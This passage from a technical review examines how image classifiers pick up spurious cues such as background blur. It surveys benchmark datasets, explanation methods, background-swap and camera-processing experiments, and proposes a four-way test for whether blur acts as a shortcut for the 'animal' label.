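Waterbirds has only two categories and one correlation strength. For finer control, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) generated the images in *Spawrious* with Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from written descriptions. Each description combined one of four dog breeds with one of six locations, such as a beach or a jungle, and often a pose, a fur colour and a time of day. A second program captioned the images, and the researchers discarded those whose captions did not mention the dog. The dataset contains about 152,000 images, divided equally among the breeds.

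In the one-to-one versions, each breed has its own location, which appears in 97% of its pictures in one half of the training data and 87% in the other. The remaining pictures of all four breeds share another location. In the test, every breed appears somewhere else. In the hard version, for example, bulldogs are mostly in the jungle in training but in the mountains in the test, where most of the dachshunds were in training. A classifier that used only the location would score about 94% on a same-source test of this version and 0% on the shifted test.

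In the many-to-many versions, two of the four breeds appear only in one pair of locations during training, and the other two appear only in a second pair. The location therefore narrows the choice to two breeds, and the classifier still has to use the dog's appearance to tell them apart. In the test, the two pairs of breeds swap locations.

| ResNet-50, standard training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
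| One-to-one, shifted test | 77% | 77% | 71% |
| Many-to-many, shifted test | 84% | 53% | 59% |

On same-source tests, the networks scored 98–99% in every version. Their errors on shifted tests followed the planted correlation. In the hard one-to-one version, the most common mistake was labelling a dachshund as a labrador. The test dachshunds stood in snow, as most labradors had in the training images. The difficulty of recognising dogs in unfamiliar locations alone would not explain why the mistakes matched the training backgrounds.

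The easy, medium and hard versions have the same correlation strengths and differ only in which breeds are paired with which locations. Lynch and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for the differences in difficulty. They chose the final pairings partly by how a standard network performed on them, so the scores do not represent a typical pairing.

Generated pictures may also contain correlations that nobody planted. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on Stable Diffusion images of ImageNet categories, all compressed with the same high-quality setting. The networks' features still revealed traces of compression and resizing about as well as features learned from real photographs. The researchers suggest that the generator reproduces the traces that accompany each category in its own training data. Possibly, training at only one compression setting also doesn't teach a network to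 ignore compression.

### Whether planted cues are too strong or too crude

The correlations in these datasets are much stronger than those found by audits. Cramér's V between background and bird is about 0.87 in Waterbirds, compared with 0.047 for compression in ImageNet-1k and 0.255 for camera settings in Re-LAION. A cut-out bird can also have an unnaturally sharp edge, or lighting that does not match the water behind it. A network that fails on such images might still do well on ordinary photographs, despite the correlations in them.

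Experiments that vary the correlation's strength partly answer this objection. In the compression experiment, reliance grew with the strength of the correlation, so it was not limited to extreme settings. But the weak correlations caused no noticeable loss of accuracy, and the natural correlation in ImageNet is weaker still. On this evidence, the critics are right that a result at 95% is a poor guide to the damage at 5%. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also found that networks tended to have higher average group accuracy when the planted correlation was weaker. However, the weaker versions had one underrepresented group instead of two, so strength was not the only difference.

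Varying the strength of the planted correlation does not show whether the cue itself is too crude. A network may use a bright watermark but ignore a subtle cue that is equally reliable. In Hermann and colleagues' artificial data, one cue was right 85% of the time and another 90%, and networks relied too heavily on the less reliable cue when its signal was 64 times as large as the other's. A result for watermarks therefore cannot be assumed to hold for blur.

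Researchers can avoid artificial cues by selecting from real photographs. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021) does this with COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. For each of 13 pairs of objects, it uses a series of training sets with 2,000 images each. Half the images in each set contain the target, which is the object to recognise, and half contain the accompanying object. Across the series, the share of images with the accompanying object that also contain the target ranges from 2.5% to 97.5%. Selecting photographs can still change other properties along with the correlation, as in the camera experiment.

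Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the methods that do best on one spurious correlation dataset can do poorly on another, and that some of the datasets are not meaningful measures. They recommend choosing the dataset most similar to the problem at hand. A dataset of birds on the wrong landscapes is not very similar to the problem of background blur.

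### Planting background blur

The same design would work for blur. An experimenter would start with photographs that are sharp throughout, because blurring a background convincingly is much easier than restoring lost detail. In one version of the training set, half the animal photographs and half the others would get a blurred background. In further versions, the shares could be 60% and 40%, 75% and 25%, 90% and 10%, and 100% and 0%. Half of all the photographs would have blur in every version, so only the correlation between blur and category would change. The networks would then classify new photographs with every background sharp, with every background blurred, and with the correlation reversed.

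The amount of blur should vary too, because it affects how available the cue is to the network. An average blur circle of 2 pixels removes much less detail than one of 17 pixels, so the network might ignore the first and rely on the second even if both correlate equally strongly with the label. A simple Gaussian filter applies the same smoothing at every distance, while a lens blurs distant trees more than grass just behind the animal. *Natural & Adversarial Bokeh Rendering via Circle-of-Confusion Predictive Network* (2021) describes a more realistic method that adds lens-like blur to sharp, labelled photographs.

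That method lowered the accuracy of four networks by 7% on average. Nobody planted a link between blur and category in this experiment, so a drop in accuracy on blurred test images does not by itself show that a network relies on blur. The version with blur on half the photographs in each category would provide the necessary baseline.

*Bokeh Diffusion* (2025) describes another way to vary blur, which is to generate the same scene with backgrounds ranging from sharp to very soft. This would give close control over the blur, but the pictures could have the same hidden traces as other generated images.

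The compression experiments also suggest that if the experimenter edits and saves only the photographs that get blur, the network may learn to detect the editing instead of the blur. All photographs, including those with sharp backgrounds, should therefore go through the same program and be saved at the same compression setting.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted Gaussian background blur in a single category. They counted a network as reliant on the blur if adding it to images from other categories made the network assign more than 85% of them to that category. They showed that a network can learn blur as a shortcut, but they were testing explanation methods and did not vary the strength of the correlation. No published experiment appears to have varied it for blur, so nobody knows whether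 a network would learn the shortcut if, say, 70% of the animals and 14% of the other subjects in its training images had blurred backgrounds.

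## Can explanation methods reveal reliance on blur?

Adebayo and colleagues knew which of their networks relied on planted blur, so they could check whether explanation methods revealed it. This was impossible with Landecker's maps. They used three tasks: estimating bone age from X-rays of children's hands (five age groups, 12,282 training images), grading arthritis in knee X-rays (five grades, 5,778 training images) and telling ten dog breeds apart. In each task they added a cue to the images of a single category. The cue was a small hospital tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes, or Gaussian blur over the background. For comparison they trained normal networks, in which adding any of these cues changed the predicted category of fewer than 10% of images.

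Besides attribution maps, researchers tested two other kinds of explanation. Concept activation measures how strongly the classifier's prediction of a category depends on a property the user names. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a decision.

### Maps of a tag and maps of blur

The researchers computed maps with four gradient-based methods. The simplest shows the gradient for each pixel. SmoothGrad averages such maps over 50 noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network.

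If a network relies on the planted cue, the ideal map highlights only that cue. The researchers compared real maps with the ideal one using structural similarity (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 for identical images. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and scores above 0.75 as high.

| Type of map | Hands, tag | Hands, blur | Knees, tag | Knees, blur | Dogs, tag | Dogs, blur |
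|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.35 |

Every method scored at most 0.35 for blur and at least 0.47 for the tag. Guided Backpropagation did best with the tag in every task but worst with blur on the hand X-rays.

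Part of this gap may come from the measure. The ideal map for a tag is black almost everywhere, so any mostly black map resembles it, even one that misses the tag. The ideal map for blur is bright across the whole background, so a mostly black map doesn't resemble it. Another result from the experiment is consistent with this explanation. When the researchers gave tagged dog pictures to normal networks, which ignore the tag, the gradient maps scored 0.76 for similarity to the ideal tag map, compared with 0.71 for networks that did rely on the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attribution maps are prone to false alarms, but the result also makes the high scores for tags weaker evidence that the maps detect reliance on them.

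*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) tested the measure on synthetic maps. Perfect maps scored 1.000, and pure noise scored 0.965. In Adebayo and colleagues' own check, two random images scored less than 0.001, so the result seems to depend heavily on how the maps are scaled.

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* avoids this weakness by measuring the share of a map's total that falls inside the altered region. A random map gets a share equal to the fraction of the image that the region covers. The researchers trained 100 networks to tell similar bird species apart, each with one of five planted cues, including Gaussian blur outside a central circle. 70% of the networks reached more than 95% accuracy. These networks must have used the cue because the species labels had been assigned at random, so nearly 100% of the map's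 total should have fallen inside the altered region.

None of the five kinds of map they tried consistently came close. The best was SHAP, which divides the credit for a decision among the pixels by a rule from game theory. It averaged 69% when the altered region covered 40% of the picture, but its success depended strongly on the type of cue. Except for SHAP with a watermark, making a cue more visible, for example by widening the blur from 2 to 10 pixels, did not reliably increase its share of the map. Before using a map on a real network, the researchers recommend training one that must use the suspected cue and checking whether the map highlights it.

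### Why smooth areas can stay dark

A gradient map can completely miss a network's reliance on blur. Suppose a network measures fine detail by squaring the difference between neighbouring pixels, (a − b)², and outputs "animal" when the background contains little detail. At a sharp edge with a = 200 and b = 100, the detail is 10,000 and its gradient with respect to a is 2(a − b) = 200. In a blurred patch with a = b = 100, both are 0. The gradient map is dark on the blurred background that determined the label and bright on any remaining sharp edges, most likely those of the animal. Integrated Gradients also fails, because its black starting image is as smooth as the blur.

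Real networks are more complicated, and their maps are rarely this clean. Still, the example suggests that Landecker's contribution propagation, which gives missing edges as much credit as present ones, may reveal reliance on blur better than gradient methods do. Nobody appears to have tried it on a network known to rely on blur.

Like Landecker's maps, even a perfect map would show where the evidence is but not which property of it mattered. Location is enough to reveal a tag, because the viewer can look at the bright spot in the corner and see it. But blur occupies the same pixels as the grass, the colours and the lighting, so a network that uses green backgrounds and one that uses blurred backgrounds could produce the same map.

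In 2014, Landecker had to go back to the photographs to identify blur as the cue. This was easier than it might have been because many of the animal pictures in AnimalDB had blurred backgrounds.

Adebayo and colleagues also considered a harder case, in which the user sees only images without the cue and has to notice something odd about the maps. For blur, they used such images to compare the maps of networks that relied on blur with those of normal networks. Guided Backpropagation produced similar maps for both (0.64 to 0.71), so it would give little warning. The other three methods produced less similar maps (0.22 to 0.38). Those differences would help only if the maps of two normal networks were much more alike, and if the user had a normal network to compare with.

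### Naming the cue first

Concept activation methods avoid the problem of location because the user names the property to test. Adebayo and colleagues used TCAV, the best-known of these methods. The user collects images that share a property, such as a blurred background, and trains a linear classifier to separate them from other images using the activity in one layer of the network. The linear classifier's weights define a direction in that layer's activity. TCAV then calculates how the score for a category changes when the activity shifts slightly in that direction.

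On the hand X-rays, this method revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it did not reliably reveal reliance on blur, even when they tested for it. They also tested six parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect. The scores for these parts did not differ significantly between reliant and normal networks, whichever cue the researchers had planted, so a user who checked only these parts would have found nothing wrong.

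ACE, a related method, looks for concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples, and its segmentation did not work for stripes or blur.

Training-point ranking did better with blur. It estimates how the error on a test image would change if one training image counted for more:

I = −∇ℓ(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(train)

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the error with respect to the network's weights and H is the matrix of the error's second derivatives. Since this is expensive and unreliable for deep networks, the researchers calculated it on a linear model that they had trained to imitate the network. When a network relied on a cue and the test image contained it, more of the top-ranked training images contained it too. This held for blur as well as for the tag and stripes.

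A ranking puts whole photographs side by side, much as Landecker did by hand, so a property spread over the entire background can stand out. But the user has to start with a blurred test image and notice what the top-ranked images have in common. The ranking might also mislead users into thinking a network is sound, because in the networks that relied on blur, more of the top-ranked images came from the test image's own category.

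A tool that described suspicious cues in words could remove the need to guess "blur" in advance. No published study appears to have tested such a tool on background blur.

### People and programs as judges

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants received a warning about possible spurious cues. Among people who saw only the classifier's predictions, the median rating for a faulty network was 4, with or without the warning. It fell to 3 among unwarned people who saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores or training-point rankings. The explanations made people somewhat more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the network. Normal networks also received a median rating of 3 when people saw the training-point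 rankings, so the rankings did not help people distinguish faulty networks from normal ones.

Only people who had both the warning and the TCAV scores rejected the faulty networks, with a median of 2. The researchers limit even this success to visible cues, and they don't count blur as visible.

Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program. For each planted cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, using pictures of simple computer-generated shapes. The program learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, then classified the remaining 30 of each, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. With Integrated Gradients maps, the program was right at least 98.7% of the time on one collection of shapes. On the other, it was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise across the whole image. On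 the first collection, it also succeeded with pictures that did not contain the cue and came from categories unrelated to it.

So the maps contain information about shortcuts, but people cannot see it. However, the program had learned from networks with the same planted cue as the test networks, and no such networks would be available for a cue that nobody suspects. The experiment also did not include blur. Noise is the nearest substitute because it covers the whole image, but it adds fine detail, while blur removes it.

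### Searching a whole network

Looking at maps one photograph at a time is slow, and three groups have tried to search ImageNet classifiers more systematically. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) examined the 2,048 features in the layer of a ResNet-50 just before its decision. They used a network trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input, because people find the features of such networks easier to interpret. For each category, they ranked the features by average value times weight and kept the top five. Crowd workers saw the five photographs that activated each feature most strongly, along with heat maps and versions edited to strengthen the feature, and decided whether it corresponded to the main object, a separate object or the background.

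Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for combinations of features, since one feature can serve several unrelated categories. They multiplied each feature by its weight for a category and used principal component analysis to find the combinations that varied most among that category's training photographs. The category's score then becomes

f(x) = Σ αₗ(x) + constant

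where αₗ(x) is the contribution of component l to the score for photograph x. One component for hummingbirds responded to bird feeders, which are visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training photographs.

For each of the 128 components that varied most, a program altered a plain grey image to maximize the component's contribution. The researchers kept the ten components whose generated images the network most confidently assigned to the category. A person marked a component as spurious only if the generated image mainly showed an object from outside the category, the five most strongly activating photographs all showed that object, and the heat maps mostly highlighted areas outside the category's own object.

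*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requires no judgement about individual features. A vision transformer cuts a photograph into squares, called tokens, and can process it with some of them missing. The researchers removed each of the 196 squares in turn and recorded how much the network's confidence in the correct label fell. One of their two scores divides the largest fall outside the box around the object by the largest fall inside it. A score above 1 means that the most influential square lies outside the box. For photographs that all three networks classified correctly, the average was 0.64 with standard training and 0.35 with DINO, a method that first trains the network without labels. The categories "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" had the highest averages for all three networks.

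| Search | Examined | Flagged as spurious | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and Feizi | 1,160 features, 232 categories | 160 features (14%), 93 categories (40%) | Majority vote of five workers per feature |
| Neuhaus and colleagues | 10,000 components, 1,000 categories | 322 components (3%), 233 categories (23%) | About 13 hours for one researcher, plus a second person's check |
| Kang and colleagues | About 38,800 photographs | A score for each photograph, with no fixed cut-off | Existing boxes around objects, then inspection of several hundred photographs |

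The shares are not comparable. Singla and Feizi mainly chose categories in which networks were unusually accurate or inaccurate, and they flagged any feature outside the main object, whereas Neuhaus and colleagues looked only for cues strong enough to trigger the label by themselves. A high score from Kang and colleagues' method also does not always indicate a problem with the network, because some boxes are wrong and some objects, such as ping-pong balls, are so small that the network has to rely on context.

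Neuhaus and colleagues then confirmed 100 of their cues with real photographs. For each cue, they collected 75 pictures that contained the cue but not the category's object, and that at least two of four networks still assigned to the category. All four networks labelled some pictures of feeders without birds as "hummingbird", including pictures with bees on the feeder, even though "bee" is an ImageNet category. Because the researchers selected pictures that networks got wrong, the results show that a cue alone can be enough for a network to assign the category, but not how often this happens.

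They also calculated the probability that a network is more confident about a real example of the category than about a picture with only the cue. This averaged 85% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 63% for the network used in the search. For "bookshop", the search network's figure was only 33%, so it was usually more confident about other shopfronts than about bookshops.

All three searches would probably have trouble with blur, each for a different reason. Singla and Feizi's workers could have labelled a blur feature as background, but that label would not have identified the feature as blur. The researchers also warn that their method may miss cues without a location. They test a flagged region by adding noise to it. For "drake", noise in regions such as the water cut accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on parts of the bird cut it by at most 4.6. But noise adds the fine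 detail that blur removes, so if the water was blurred, accuracy may have fallen because the noise obscured the water or because it made the water less smooth.

Neuhaus and colleagues' labelling rule requires an object, so it excludes a soft green background. Their generated images also start from plain grey, which is already smooth, so a component that responds to smoothness might produce little visible change.

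Removing one square at a time works well for detecting reliance on a watermark, which may fit into one or two squares. If a fox covers 40 squares and the other 156 are blurred, removing one blurred square leaves 155. The network's confidence would hardly change even if its label depended on the blur.

Photographs with blurred backgrounds but no animal would be a better test for reliance on blur. They are easy to find, because photographs of flowers, coffee cups and people often have blurred backgrounds. If a network labelled them "animal" much more often than it did landscapes, that would strengthen the suspicion that it relies on blur, though blurring the landscapes would be a stricter test.

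## Changing the background or the camera while keeping the object

In a paired test, the experimenter changes one property of a photograph, for example by blurring the landscape, leaves the object alone, and counts how often a trained classifier's answer changes. Unlike an attribution map, this measures the effect of the property itself. The test needs no retraining, so it works on classifiers already in use, but changing only one property is difficult.

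### Cutting and pasting in ImageNet-9

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-9, the original collection of such pairs. It sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad categories (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), each with 5,045 training images and 450 test images.

The researchers moved an object by cutting it out with GrabCut, a program that traces an object's outline, and pasting it onto the background of another photograph. They first removed that photograph's own object by filling the box around it with repeated copies of the largest strip outside the box. They avoided using a neural network to generate the filling because it might have learned that a gap in a flower usually contains an insect. They also discarded bad cut-outs from the test set by hand.

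Networks trained on backgrounds alone reached about 40–50% accuracy on both new backgrounds and unaltered photographs, compared with 11% for guessing. Part of this may come from the object's size, which the filled box that replaces the object can reveal. A network trained only on objects against black still classified about 23% of the background-only pictures correctly.

These networks had nothing but backgrounds to learn from, so their scores don't show how much an ordinary network uses them. For that, Xiao and colleagues tested networks trained on normal photographs. The results for two ResNet-50s were:

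| Test picture | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine categories |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on another background from its own category | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random category | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The ImageNet network loses 20 percentage points of accuracy between the first row and the third, where the background is random. It loses 14 of those points even when the new background comes from the right category. Rough edges, traces of the old surroundings and scenes that do not quite suit the object can all contribute to that loss. Only the other 6 points depend on the background's category. For the network trained on the nine categories, the part that depends on category is 14 points. Across all the networks tested, it was 6–14 points after training on ImageNet and 13–22 after training on the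 nine categories.

Xiao and colleagues also estimated that a network needs the background to correctly classify about 35% of images. This estimate does not control for the effects of editing, because it counts images that the network classifies correctly when they are unaltered and incorrectly when the object is on a random background. The same network's accuracy fell from 86% on unaltered images to 74% when the background was replaced with one from the right category, and to 54% when it was replaced with a random one. More than a third of the fall to 54% therefore had some cause other than the background's category.

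*ImageNet-Hard* (2023) finds that only about 3% of pictures need the background, but it uses a much more generous standard, counting a picture as correct if the network classifies it correctly at any of the zoom settings tried. By that standard, one network could classify 98.75% of whole pictures and 95.50% of pictures with the background masked. Nearly half of all ImageNet pictures also passed with the object masked, so many pictures contain enough evidence in either the object or the background alone. The share that needs the background depends heavily on how many zoom settings are tried.

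For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found a background that made the network name the background's category instead of the object's. One insect background did this to 52% of the objects that were not insects. They searched for the worst backgrounds, so these figures do not measure how often an ordinary change of scene causes an error.

More training data did not help much. The gap between right-category and random backgrounds stayed almost the same when the researchers varied the training set from a quarter of ImageNet-9's size to four times its size. This is what one would expect of a shortcut. (Training on pictures with swapped backgrounds did reduce the gap, and belongs with the remedies.)

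### Following the background through a network

Newer networks still use information from backgrounds. *ObjectCompose* (2024), which masks either the object or its surroundings, found that background cues can still influence DINOv2, a large network trained without labels. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) tested 35 models on backgrounds without objects, and the models often ranked the correct category among their top five guesses.

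The same study pasted objects onto plain black, plain white and random noise, and accuracy varied little among the three. Black and white are perfectly smooth, while the noise contains detail at every scale, so accuracy on the noise should have differed if smoothness behind the object strongly affected the choice of category. This is limited evidence about blur, because a flat black surface is not much like blurred grass, and accuracy measures whether a model chooses the right category, not whether it leans towards animals in general.

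Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, used the ImageNet-9 pairs to find out what happens to the background's influence inside a network. They took a picture whose background came from the object's own category and a partner with the same object, in the same place, on a random background. They ran both through the network. At one layer, they copied the values at the background positions from the partner's run into the original's run, and then let the network finish. The share of the background's effect that this removes is

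W = (z − z′)/(z − z₀)

where z is the original picture's score for the predicted category, z₀ is the partner's score for that category, and z′ is the score after copying. Suppose the new background lowers the score for "dog" from 8 to 5. If copying at an early layer gives 5.6, then W = 2.4/3 = 0.8, and most of the effect is gone. If copying at a late layer gives 7.7, then W = 0.1, and the network still behaves almost as if it had the old background.

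W fell to 0.2 or less and stayed there for at least three consecutive tested layers in 84% of pairs for a ResNet-50 and 87% for a vision transformer. The drop typically came about two thirds of the way through the network. By then the background's influence had spread to positions that correspond to the object, or to parts of the network that don't correspond to any position. Wang and Lu calculated both percentages after excluding pairs in which the background didn't clearly affect the score.

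For comparison, replacing a background with another of the same type, such as one land scene with another, did not produce the same pattern. Enlarging the copied region delayed the loss of control but did not prevent it. Some loss is built into the vision transformer because its final label comes from a separate summary that the copying does not alter.

An attribution map drawn from a late layer can highlight the fox even though the values there already contain information about the grass behind it. To find out whether the background matters, it is safer to change the picture than to change or inspect the last layers.

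Wang and Lu also trained a small module that rebuilds the background values at a suitable layer. It reduced the gap between right-category and random backgrounds from 14.1 to 7.7 points for the ResNet-50 and from 13.1 to 7.0 for the vision transformer. However, someone has to supply a mask showing where the background is. This ResNet-50 got only 76% of the unaltered pictures right, so its results are not comparable with those of Xiao and colleagues, and the 14.1-point gap is not evidence that networks have become more dependent on backgrounds since 2020.

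### Compression and sharpening that agree or conflict with the category

Changing how a picture is processed can matter as much as changing the scene. Ramos and colleagues tested 47 encoders, networks that convert images into features. Of these, 24 were trained on pictures with captions (vision-language encoders such as CLIP), 11 on pictures with category labels, and 12 on pictures alone.

They altered ImageNet pictures by compressing, sharpening or resizing them, or by changing the rule that calculates new pixels during resizing. As in the compression experiments described earlier, a program classified each test picture by its closest reference pictures, here the ten closest, and the researchers varied which of the references had the same processing:

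| References from the correct category | All other references | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same processing as the test picture | Same | Baseline |
| Different | Different | Usually slightly below the baseline |
| Same | Different | Higher for sensitive encoders |
| Different | Same | Lower for sensitive encoders |

In an example from one of the most sensitive encoders, four of the ten most similar pictures belonged to the correct category at baseline. With the content of the pictures unchanged, this rose to eight when the processing agreed with the category and fell to two when it conflicted.

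Most robustness tests resemble the second row, because they alter all the test pictures in the same way and leave the training pictures alone. The effect of processing appears only when it is more common in some categories than in others, as background blur is in a collection of animal portraits and landscapes. The small loss in the second row would therefore understate how much processing can matter.

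Compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing. Sharpening is the closest of these to blur. It calculates

S = αI + (1 − α)B

where I is the original brightness of a pixel, B is its brightness in a blurred copy, and α is 1, 2 or 4. With α = 2, a pixel of brightness 200 whose blurred value is 170 becomes 400 − 170 = 230, so differences from the surroundings grow. An encoder that confuses sharpness with content in this test could plausibly do the same with background blur. But the experimenters sharpened the whole picture, including the object, so the result does not show how the encoders respond to a soft background behind a sharp fox.

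The vision-language encoders were the most sensitive, and those trained only on pictures were the least. Ramos and colleagues suspect that heavily altering the training pictures, including by random blurring, protects the picture-only encoders. The planted compression settings described earlier are stronger evidence of where this sensitivity comes from.

### One scene, two cameras

To compare cameras, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They used the same angle, no flash and automatic exposure.

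In the search test described earlier, each encoder had to find the partner of a given photograph. Every encoder did worse when the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the starting photograph, and some fell from nearly perfect accuracy to below 85%.

Since the scene was the same, this is good evidence that the type of camera affects the features, but it is poor evidence about background blur. The older cameras were almost all compacts, whose small sensors keep most of a scene sharp, and only 80 of the 1,460 photographs came from a camera with a large sensor. Phones and older cameras also differ in how they sharpen, compress and colour a picture, and the test changes all of these at once.

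To check whether encoders capture information about the camera itself, the researchers also collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with Exif tags. They covered the central 90% of each photograph, which reduced recognition of ImageNet categories almost to chance. For most vision-language encoders, a linear classifier using features from the remaining border could still tell smartphones from other cameras more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

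Aperture was much harder to predict. The best encoders were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing among the 17 possible values, from f/1.8 to f/11. Accuracy reached about 30% for focal length, which had 13 possible values, but a focal length of 4 mm almost certainly means a phone, so this result may reflect the same information as camera type.

The weak result for aperture does not show that encoders ignore depth of field. If the mask is a centred square, covering 90% of an image 224 pixels wide leaves a border about 6 pixels wide. That is too narrow for a 17-pixel blur circle, and no sharp subject remains for comparison. Ramos and colleagues got up to about 18% for aperture with the whole picture visible, but the encoder could then also use the content, for instance by recognising a portrait. The same aperture can also produce a soft background or a sharp one,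 as the earlier example with the 50 mm lens showed.

Accuracy was higher on ImageNet-ES, an existing collection of ImageNet pictures rephotographed with different camera settings. About half the time, the best encoders correctly identified which of four apertures had been used. But because the photographed pictures are flat, opening the lens changes the brightness and perhaps the overall sharpness, and cannot blur the background separately from the subject.

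### Blurring the whole picture

Early tests blurred the whole image evenly. In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) simulated an out-of-focus lens by spreading each pixel of an ImageNet photograph over a disc. The widest disc was about 11 pixels across in an image 256 pixels wide, compared with 17 pixels for the blur behind the fox in the telephoto example.

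They tested VGG-16, a standard network of the time, and counted an answer as right if the correct category was among its five best guesses. Accuracy fell steadily as the discs grew, from 91% on sharp pictures to 61% on the most blurred. They then trained the network briefly on further pictures:

| Further training | Sharp test pictures | Strongly blurred test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 61.0% |
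| Sharp and strongly blurred pictures | 91.0% | 87.9% |
| Strongly blurred pictures only | 16.1% | 88.4% |

The original network lost 30 points on blurred pictures, and further training recovered about 27 of them. Blurred pictures therefore still contain nearly all the information this network needs, and missing detail can explain at most about 3 points of the loss. Most of the loss came from the mismatch between the test and training pictures. The result in the last row confirms this, because the network trained further on blurred pictures alone failed on most sharp ones, even though sharp pictures contain more information.

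A mismatch between training and test images can lower accuracy even when the classifier has learned no shortcut, as an unfamiliar watermark can. Uniform blur also degrades the object as well as the background. *Contextual fusion enhances robustness to image blurring* (2024) blurred only the object and found that the features of an object-recognition network shifted, while those of a scene-recognition network changed much less. The comparison covers only a few categories, but it suggests why a useful test of background blur has to leave the object sharp.

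### Blur that depends on distance

A more realistic program blurs each part of a picture according to its distance from the plane of focus. *3D Common Corruptions*, a collection of test distortions published in 2022, includes two such changes: "near focus", which keeps the closer part of the scene sharp and blurs what lies behind it, and "far focus", which does the reverse. In a photograph with an animal in front, near focus leaves the animal mostly sharp. If a network does much worse under far focus, the cause is probably the loss of detail on the animal. However, accuracy averaged over many categories cannot show whether near focus makes the network predict "animal" more often.

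*Natural & Adversarial Bokeh Rendering via Circle-of-Confusion Predictive Network* searches for blur that causes mistakes. Its program adds blur to a picture that is sharp throughout, using a depth map that gives the distance of each pixel. The attack changes the depth map, but not the program, until the classifier mislabels the picture. It had high success rates against four standard networks. Since the distances no longer have to match the scene, the blur may fall on part of the object or form patterns that no lens would produce. The attack shows that some lens-like blur can change a label, which is a much weaker result than showing that classifiers treat ordinary background blur as evidence of an animal.

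Xiao and colleagues came closest to the right test by making a version of ImageNet-9 with a blurred background behind a sharp object. They report, without giving figures, that accuracy was higher than for objects on a black background and lower than for objects on a sharp background from the same category. They interpret this to mean that a blurred scene still gives some hint of the category.

Seven of the nine categories are animals. If blur made a network favour animals in general, total accuracy would hardly show it, because the network would still have to choose between a dog and a primate. A more informative measure would be how many of the 900 vehicle and instrument test pictures the network reclassifies as animals when the background is blurred. Nobody appears to have published that count, or any newer test that blurs or sharpens only the background and reports animals and other subjects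 separately.

### A four-way test for background blur

Such a test needs pictures of animals and of other subjects, each in two versions, one with a sharp background and one with a blurred background. The experimenter records how often the classifier labels a picture "animal", not how often it is right. For a classifier with 1,000 categories, the experimenter can add up the probabilities of all the animal categories.

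Different explanations predict different patterns. The percentages below are invented to show the direction of each effect:

| Classifier | Animal, sharp | Animal, blurred | Other, sharp | Other, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores background blur | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Counts blur as evidence of an animal | 80% | 95% | 5% | 20% |
| Loses information that it was using | 90% | 75% | 10% | 25% |
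| Finds the subject more easily | 90% | 95% | 10% | 5% |
| Uses only "blurred means animal" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

If the classifier uses blur as a cue for animals, blurring the background raises the number of "animal" answers both for pictures of animals and for pictures of other subjects. If blurring instead removes useful information, such as the forest around a deer or the street around a bicycle, the classifier finds the two kinds of picture harder to tell apart, so "animal" answers fall for animals and rise for other subjects. Because "animal" answers rise for other subjects in both cases, identifying a shortcut requires checking whether they also rise for animals.

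Let a be the change in "animal" answers for animal pictures and n the change for other subjects, both in percentage points. The average (a + n)/2 measures the general shift towards "animal", and the difference a − n measures whether the classifier has become better or worse at telling animal pictures from others. In the second row of the table, a and n are both 15, so the shift is 15 and the difference is 0. In the third row, a is −15 and n is 15, so the shift is 0 and the difference is −30. A real classifier may well show both effects, and then neither number will be 0.

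Average accuracy would not reveal the shortcut in the second row. With equal numbers of animals and other subjects, accuracy is (80 + 95)/2 = 87.5% with sharp backgrounds and (95 + 80)/2 = 87.5% with blurred ones. Blurring the background reduces errors on the animals but adds the same number on the bicycles. Someone who tested only animals would conclude that blur improves the classifier.

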